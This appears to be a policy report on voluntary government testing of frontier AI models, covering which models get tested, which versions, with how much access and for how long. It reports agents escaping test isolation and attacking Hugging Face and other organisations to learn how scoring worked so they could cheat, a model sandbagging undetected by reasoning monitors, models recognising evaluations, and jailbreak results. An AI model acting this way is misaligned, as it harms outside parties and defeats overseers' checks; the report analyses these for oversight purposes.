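In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government reviews, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials had been pressing the company by email. Meta did not publicly confirm the emails' contents, and *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the Times relied on four people.

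*US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta's policy team as locked in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department, so Meta had not refused to sign an agreement. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, also suggests this. It is not known whether Meta signed.

Meta had long taken part in activities that resemble government testing. It was among the companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. In February 2024, NIST (2024) listed Meta and Microsoft as members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium. The same list includes Mastercard, Kaiser Permanente and Iowa State University, so membership did not mean handing over a model.

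A company could put in place every safeguard listed in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 without giving CAISI access to any of its models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The signatories agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

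Amazon and Nvidia also build general-purpose models, but neither appears in NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026. It is not known whether the government has asked either for access. Five of six major American developers had agreements in June by the Times's count, which evidently did not treat Amazon and Nvidia as major developers. Including them makes it five of eight. The White House may see Nvidia differently, since Nvidia's chief executive signed the accord, which concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models.

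None of these companies is publicly known to have refused a government request to test its models. But if one had refused privately, the public couldn't tell whether it had refused or had never been asked.

### What the count of evaluations leaves out

If all "more than 40" evaluations that NIST reported took place after the August 2024 agreements, CAISI completed about two a month. It is harder to establish what those evaluations were.

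NIST did not say whether testing one model for hacking, chemistry and biology counts as one evaluation or three, so the 40 evaluations could cover fewer than 40 models. It is also unclear how many took place while a developer could still change its plans, because the announcement gives the count just after a sentence covering tests before release, assessments after release and "other research". Some evaluations involved advanced models that were unreleased at the time of the announcement, but NIST did not name them.

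To measure coverage, an outsider would need a list of the models that developers offered, the ones CAISI asked for and did not get, and the ones it was offered but did not test. No such list is public. Models can fall into the last group because CAISI is small. Suppose a company builds eight models in a year and offers six, but CAISI has staff to test only four. Half the models go untested, but the company withheld only two of them. The other two went untested because CAISI lacked staff, which raises questions about its budget and priorities but is not evidence that the company had something to hide.

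### Britain's pledges and two disputes

Britain sought promises of access before its institute existed. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, a group of governments and leading AI companies backed a plan to test models before and after release. The companies included those three, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The plan was not legally binding, and the June promise did not clearly require access before release, because a company can give a government priority access to a model that is already on sale.

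In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them first, and that Anthropic had done the same with its latest models in March. It reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Much of the report relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark spoke on the record and did not dispute the point about Anthropic. He said the company was working with the institute on how pre-release testing might work, and that the idea was hard to put into practice.

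The institute's publications are consistent with that account. Its first set of results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models that were already public. But in June Anthropic announced that it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI's o1 went through the joint test in December. Politico's report is therefore good evidence only for the spring of 2024. Clark's explanation also looks more credible in hindsight than it may have at the time, since Anthropic did what it said it was working towards. Meta made no comparable announcement that year.

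The second dispute was about timing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a safety document on it some weeks later. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the British institute was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5.

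Both sides could be right about the facts they relied on. The company's answer established that the model was tested, but not that it was tested before the public got it. If a developer calls a public model "experimental" and treats a later, general launch as the real release, it can count a test done between the two dates as testing before release, although anybody could already use the model. The institute could settle such disputes by publishing the date it received each model.

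### Models used only inside the company

Most of the arrangements described so far are timed around a model's release. Under the executive order, for example, the government's access comes before a covered model goes to trusted partners. If a company never plans to give a model to anyone outside, no release triggers that access. The company may ask the government to assess a model still in development, but nothing prompts it to do so.

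Some of the unreleased models that CAISI evaluated may have been meant only for in-house use, but NIST did not specify whether their developers planned to release them.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed this gap in practice. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a hacking test and broken into another organisation's systems. Meta's evaluation partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment and left internet access open. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it. The office compared it to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that they showed the risks of using unreleased models internally, particularly with reduced safeguards. Among other things, it asked how the controls on Meta's internal models differ from those on its public ones, and whether Meta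 had notified any federal agency.

A senator had to ask the second question by letter because there was no routine federal report to consult. The incident also shows that a government evaluation in the final month before release would come too late to address this kind of risk, even if the developer cooperated completely. The harm came from the company's own testing, which begins long before a model is ready to launch. However, these incidents happened during evaluations meant to find dangerous abilities, and a developer that ran fewer such tests would have had less to disclose.

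The September accord applies earlier in development than the executive order because it calls for controls during training. Mascellino reports that it covers the danger that models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and an outside auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work.

### Models below the threshold or outside the subject

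A model can also miss a government test because it falls outside the test's scope. The framework that the White House completed in August 2026 covers the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISI's own agreements are broader, so a model whose danger is biological could still reach government testers through them. Whether it does depends on the developer and on how CAISI uses its time.

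Outsiders cannot tell which models fall under the August framework, because the threshold is classified. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the metrics or even when companies would begin using them. The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because attackers would learn from a published hacking benchmark what officials consider dangerous, and developers would be able to train models specifically for it.

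The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outside party to catch errors. If the agency set the threshold for coverage too high, a dangerous model would fall outside the framework even if its developer had withheld nothing. A customer who learned that the model was "not covered" might take that to mean it was safe.

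### Developers abroad

NIST has announced no agreement with a developer based outside the United States, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. A foreign developer has less to gain from good relations with the Commerce Department than an American one does, and a Chinese company could hardly give American security officials an unreleased model without consulting its own government. CAISI's official role also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, which gives a Chinese company another reason not to volunteer.

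Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, so the British institute mostly depends on voluntary cooperation from companies that another government can regulate, reward or pressure more easily.

If a foreign developer sells access to a model but keeps the weights, government testers can examine only the version that ordinary customers get, including its safeguards, and the developer can change the model or close the testers' account. Testers do not depend on the developer in this way when it publishes the weights.

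### Open weights and testing without consent

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its main models, so CAISI needed no agreement with it to evaluate them. CAISI's evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three of these models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with American models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One experiment tested the models' safeguards against jailbreaking, which means phrasing a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A developer expecting such a result would have had good reason to decline the test, but DeepSeek had no chance to do so. CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

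When models have open weights, testers rather than developers choose which model and version to test and how long to keep it. Testers can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They can publish their results without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a university with enough computing power can repeat the work. In these respects, the evidence on DeepSeek is better than the evidence on most American models that CAISI has examined under its agreements.

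The government normally tests open-weight models after release, because testing them earlier requires the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated three models that DeepSeek had released in January, May and August 2025. Its report came out eight months after the first release and more than a month after the last, when many people already had copies. If testers find that a model is dangerous, a company that runs it on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The findings can still warn possible users and help defenders prepare.

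Testing without consent also has a selection effect, because the government chooses which models to examine. CAISI's mandate steers it towards foreign systems, and the August framework excludes open-weight models for now. An open model from a small American company could go untested because no official thought it important. The DeepSeek results are informative about DeepSeek, but CAISI did not choose its sample to represent open models in general.

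### Caution or pressure

The worry about selection assumes that careful developers volunteer and careless ones stay away. The first two American signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, fit that pattern reasonably well, since both had made safety part of their public identity, but they also had other reasons to sign. NIST presented the August 2024 agreements as building on President Biden's executive order and on commitments that leading developers had already made to his administration. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. A company that would prefer to avoid legislation benefits from showing that voluntary agreements work.

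Caution less easily explains who signed in May 2026. One signatory was xAI, which safety researchers at rival companies had criticised the year before for launching Grok 4 without a published safety report. If caution decided who signed, xAI would probably have been among the last to do so.

Alarm about a particular model is a plausible alternative explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first restricted it to selected organisations. CAISI's new agreements came about four weeks later, and the executive order four weeks after that. Officials who had just seen what one company's model could do had an obvious reason to ask about other companies' models, and none of those companies had much reason to be the only one to refuse.

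The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. NIST's announcement attributes the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, and doesn't mention Mythos. The plan dates from July 2025, so at least some of the work probably began before the alarm. The evidence of pressure on Meta is more direct, because the Times described officials' emails to the company. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name".

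McCormick and colleagues had hundreds of health plans to study, but there are too few AI companies to test either explanation statistically. Caution probably explains some of the participation in 2024, and pressure probably explains more of it in 2026. Government pressure is mildly good news for anyone relying on the tests, because it brings in some developers that would otherwise have stayed out and so makes the signatories more like the industry as a whole.

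Defenders of voluntary testing have a strong reply to the criticism that its coverage is poor. By mid-2026, five of the six companies usually counted as leading American developers had agreements with CAISI and the sixth was negotiating, though no statute required any of them to do so. If the greatest dangers come from the most capable models, and these companies build most of them, it matters much less that dozens of smaller developers have no agreement. An official worried about a sudden advance in models' hacking ability had a contact at nearly every American company likely to produce one.

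The reply works better for companies than for models. Suppose each of the six companies builds ten models in a year that differ enough to need separate tests, and the five signatories submit three each. Testers then cover 83% of developers but only 25% of models. The lower figure need not be alarming if the 15 submitted models are the most capable ones. But they might instead be the ones closest to public launch, while each company's strongest model is still used only by its own engineers. Pressure to sign an agreement has little effect on which of these happens, because the company still chooses which models to submit.

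## Which version is tested, with how much access and for how long

A developer that has agreed to a test and picked a model still decides which version the testers get, how much access they have to it and how many days they have to test it. These decisions affect what a result is evidence of, but launch announcements rarely disclose them.

### One name, many systems

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and towards the end they may have several candidates for launch. They choose one, add filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and sell all of this under one name. The same name may also cover a setting that gives the model longer to reason, or a version with different safeguards for a particular customer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler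 and colleagues (2026) warn against testing one of these parts and treating the result as if it applied to the whole product.

Testers who get an early checkpoint can start before the company has finished the model. If they find a dangerous skill, the company has time to deal with it, and there is good reason to check the finished model for it too. If they find none, later training may still add one.

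The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, reports that Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to UK AISI and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The testers sent Anthropic summaries of their findings, and Anthropic compared these with its own work on the early and final versions. This is a sensible way to relate findings about the early versions to the final one, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. xAI told the institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that was used in the last round of outside tests, but it did not name the testers.

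Tools and updates can make even a test of the launch version out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anyone who tested Astra alone before its launch had tested a component of that later product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the software around a model can change its performance considerably even when the model stays the same.

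An update to the model can make a larger difference. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. Applying the old figure to the new model would have overstated the rate by about 50 percentage points, and the next update could raise the rate.

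Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to every finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also want auditors in longer engagements to develop statistical signatures of a model to check whether the company is selling the version they examined.

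### With and without safeguards

NIST said the models that CAISI often receives have "reduced or removed" safeguards, and the difference affects how testers can interpret the results. A company can switch off the filters but leave the model's training alone, so the model still refuses many of the requests it was trained to refuse. Or it can supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 a helpful-only version, while Google DeepMind only switched off the filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a model with only its filters off does badly on a chemistry test, the testers still have to work out whether it was unable to answer or was refusing to.

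A helpful-only version is the better guide to the worst that could happen if every safeguard failed, but testing it cannot show how likely the safeguards are to fail. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, while trusted organisations continued to use Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that got round its cybersecurity protections, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, after dealing with the jailbreak. Officials had known since April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, but they needed to know whether the safeguards would keep that skill from the public, which testing Mythos could not show.

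A test of safeguards may also cover only some of them. In its Astra system card, OpenAI reported jailbreak tests on the model without its production filters, and warned that these tests measured only one layer of protection. The results probably make the product look easier to misuse than it is. To find out what a determined customer could get out of Astra, a tester has to attack the version on sale, with every layer in place, and repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes a layer.

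### Five attempts at one test

The hypothetical market of 100 models gave each developer one attempt at the government's test. Suppose instead that a developer has five versions of a dangerous model, and that the test catches a dangerous version 80% of the time. If the five results are independent, the chance that the test catches all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one version passes is therefore

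1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

The chance that at least one dangerous version passes is 20% with one attempt, 36% with two and 89% with ten. To keep the chance at 20% over five attempts, the government would need a test that catches nearly 96% of dangerous versions.

The developer may do this in good faith, launching the version that passed because it believes that version is the safest of the five. Customers are still misled if they hear only about the pass. When every developer in the hypothetical market took the test once, 5% of the models that passed were dangerous. If every developer could try up to five times, about 13 of the 20 dangerous models would eventually pass, along with nearly all of the 80 safe ones, and 14% of the passing models would be dangerous.

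The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Results can differ because of luck in the testing or because the versions themselves differ. Without either, all five versions would get the same result, and the extra attempts would not help the developer. Real results for closely related versions fall between fully independent and identical, so 67% is best taken as an upper figure for a test of this accuracy. A version may also pass because the developer found and removed the problem, which is one of the benefits supporters of voluntary testing hope for.

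A record of every attempt would let customers account for the selection. If the record showed that a model failed four times before it passed, a customer should conclude that the model is almost certainly dangerous, unless the developer can show what it changed. A dangerous model would produce that sequence about 8 times in 100, and a safe one about 6 times in a million. Testers could also run a second, fresh test on the version that passed. Only a fifth of the dangerous versions that got through would pass again, which would cut the 67% to about 13%.

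Government testers can count the versions they receive, so repeated submissions are much more likely to mislead the public than the officials who ran the tests. But a developer can privately run public benchmarks on every candidate and submit only the one that does best, and testers can't count those trial runs. This would be harder to do with a classified test, which is a reason to keep some tests secret.

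### The leaderboard case

The nearest documented case of selection among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popularity. Visitors type in a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images.

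The researchers couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they ran an experiment with their own models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' or laboratories' models could fit between them on the leaderboard. The gap is within the margin of error, so a company that can keep the higher score benefits from random variation. If s₁ to s_N are the scores of N equally good versions, then E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁] whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all.

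When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. It is less clear how much a company gains from dozens of versions. Singh and colleagues estimated this with a simulation, but they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this interest.

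The Chatbot Arena case shows that large developers tested multiple versions privately when a tester's rules allowed it, but it is not evidence about government tests. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, and companies want a high score there because it helps them sell. Nobody has shown that a developer took version after version to CAISI or UK AISI until one passed. The researchers propose publishing every score, including those of private versions, and setting a public limit, perhaps three, on how many versions a company can test at once. A government institute could do part of this without revealing any secrets by disclosing how many versions of a model it had tested.

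### How far testers can see

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs. They can still get much more than an ordinary customer does, such as early checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may let testers retrain the model on their own data. White-box access covers everything, including the internal signals that show how the model arrived at an answer. Testers can have much of this access without taking away a copy of the weights, by working through a controlled connection or on the company's premises.

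Testers who see only a model's outputs have particular trouble ruling out a dangerous skill, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible requests. Reading the model's written reasoning can help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that it revealed many cases of the model cheating.

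Reasoning records may be losing some of this value. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall. But reasoning records with nothing incriminating in them give a tester in 2026 less assurance than they gave METR a year earlier.

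Testers can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting the model, such as whether the company's own staff got a worse result. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's questions, and METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. The value of such answers depends on the company's candour, so a tester who can inspect the company's full evaluation reports is in a stronger position than one who is merely assured that they contain nothing contradictory.

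In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of deeper access depends on the audit task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far inside a model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditing network was. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to a different one. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra questions and computing power helped more than deeper access.

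A third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models. Most of the benefit of access came with the first internal layer the auditor could read, and deeper access did not reliably help it detect kinds of lie absent from its training. The other two tasks used tiny models that the researchers had built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to a test of weapons knowledge in a leading commercial model. They do suggest that a tester refused one kind of access can sometimes compensate with more questions or more computing power, but not when the concern is that the company is manipulating the evidence.

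A small budget can limit a test as much as restricted access can. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate a model's cyber capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute wants readers to interpret every estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could misuse a helpful-only model, that a leak about weaknesses in the filters would help attackers, and that someone who closely examined the internals might work out valuable trade secrets. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, sets out these risks for each type of access and ways to reduce them. Officials with security clearances may pose less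 risk than most outside researchers. Even so, none of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison reported giving an outside tester more than black-box access to its leading model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels based on how much access and time auditors have. They designed the scale for private firms auditing whole companies, but it is also useful for government tests because they describe what an audit at each level would probably miss.

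| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Skills that are hard to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, many internal documents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
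| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, and any system or decision they choose | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware, sites at short notice | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026 the researchers considered level 1 the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them without verifying it. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful mainly to buyers who trust the company.

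The researchers guess, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. CAISI has $10 million a year and seems to complete about two evaluations a month, or roughly $400,000 each even if it spends money on nothing else. It could not do level 2 work on every model at that rate. CAISI's access to classified knowledge is an advantage the scale does not capture, but secret knowledge of weapons does not help an official find out whether a company has an undisclosed model.

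A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and more access does not fully solve this problem. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't say so. OpenAI lists the same awareness among the limits on its results for Astra. A law that forced companies to submit their models would not reduce this problem.

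### Days and weeks

System cards sometimes state how long outside testers had with a model. miclchen used an AI model and spot checks to collect these statements, and others from the testers' own reports, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table gives the stated durations for some models released in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
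| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
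| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

Many companies don't disclose how long testing lasted, so these cases may not be typical. They also don't show that government testers are getting less time. UK AISI had 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and the institute could presumably reuse much of its earlier work.

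Some testers have openly acknowledged the effects of short testing windows. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. This was probably the right decision, and it is more informative than a hurried all-clear. METR noted in its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that it had done the work in "only three weeks". Anthropic described the notice it gave testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as fairly short. UK AISI had received an early version seven days before launch.

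Charnock and colleagues write that testers with one to three weeks can usually find obvious weaknesses by using existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but seldom have time to design a new test, build the software that would get the best performance from the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the tests in the table, only METR's three-week test of GPT-5 comes close to that length.

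### What fits into thirty days

The usual European minimum of 20 business days is at least 26 calendar days, close to the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 executive order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If a developer offers the full 30 days, government testers could do considerably better than they did with Opus 4.6. They could run their existing tests, look into surprising results and perhaps build one or two new tests for skills that earlier models lacked.

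Testers with 30 days would have little time to check a repair. Suppose they report a serious problem on day 20 and the company takes a week to retrain the model. The testers then have three days to find out whether the retraining fixed the problem and whether it caused another. If they run out of time, the version people use will have had only a three-day test, and the more thorough results will describe the version it replaced.

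Starting earlier helps with this but widens the gap between the tested and released versions. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within a 20-day window, a model may change so much that the two versions differ too much. The obvious compromise is to test an early checkpoint at length and then the final version briefly. The order permits this, since a developer can involve the government while it is still developing a model, but does not require it.

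All of these arrangements rest on the assumption that the danger begins when a model leaves the company. The Future of Life Institute reported that outside testers finished their safety evaluations of GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly to its own staff. xAI said that outside safety testing of Grok 4 was finished before the model was deployed broadly within the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

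In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on its own computers. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

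The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident publicly two days later. It had not known that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A government test scheduled around a release date would not have covered that model, however many days the testers had. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A longer pre-release test of Sol probably would not have predicted the attack either, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which ran for days, and together they did things that they could not have done alone.

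OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings that an outside tester would not have seen. In May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations in early July after a related failure and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents set up a new message board. When OpenAI later developed Astra, it required the model to pass alignment checks before staff could use it internally. These checks come at the right stage, but they are OpenAI's own and the company can change them.

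The investigation afterwards also shows how access affects findings. OpenAI let in three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response, as well as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was off limits to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the scope and general terms of the work.

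Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when they found gaps in the data. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and ended with about 1,300. Many of the records have gaps, and the researchers believe that together they capture a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the company had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The researchers stood by those conclusions but acknowledged that some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing had reflected a worry that companies might not invite outsiders to investigate the next serious incident.

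## What happens after a test finds a problem

When government testers find a serious problem in a model, they normally tell the developer first, since only the developer can change the model. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law on what must happen next, so the developer makes most of the later decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Limits on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the developer | The testers | CAISI's agreements support sharing information, but impose no publicly known deadline |
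| Telling other agencies | The testers and their departments | None publicly known, though officials from other agencies sometimes take part in CAISI's tests |
| Telling the public | The testers or the developer | Neither has to publish, and confidentiality or official secrecy may stop the testers from doing so |
| Fixing the problem | The developer | Testers can recommend a repair but cannot require one |
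| Delaying the release | The developer | Testers cannot order a delay, though other parts of government can sometimes use powers meant for other purposes |

What counts as a repair depends on the problem. A developer can often fix a flaw in its safeguards quickly. OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

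A dangerous skill is harder to deal with. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network, and the model completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Much of that skill also makes a model good at ordinary programming, so a developer will usually keep it and rely on safeguards or restrict who can use the model. The institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately for this reason. If the problem is the model's behavior, such as ignoring the limits of its task, the developer may have to retrain it.

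### An incident during the British institute's own testing

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI detected an unusual transfer of data, according to OpenAI. The institute had been giving AI agents a hacking challenge, and some had targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

In its incident report, AISI said it had run the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, took the other two. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

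The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI also published a description of its model's actions, explaining that the institute considered them unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the test and weren't needed to complete it. In one case the model had made a server reachable from the public internet, but the setup did not work.

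The institute responded quickly and candidly, though no law on AI testing required it to. But it had more control than usual. It was running the test, so it could stop the agents without asking anyone, and it was reporting on its own work as much as on the companies' models. When it finds a problem in a model that a company is about to launch, it can't stop the launch.

### GPT-6 Astra

The institute's work on GPT-6 Astra is a more typical case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra took unsanctioned attack actions in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute tested Astra before OpenAI released it publicly on 3 September, but published the results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

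In the meantime, customers had OpenAI's account. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. One of the tests behind this claim drew on the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and watched whether a model would attack the security systems around the test instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

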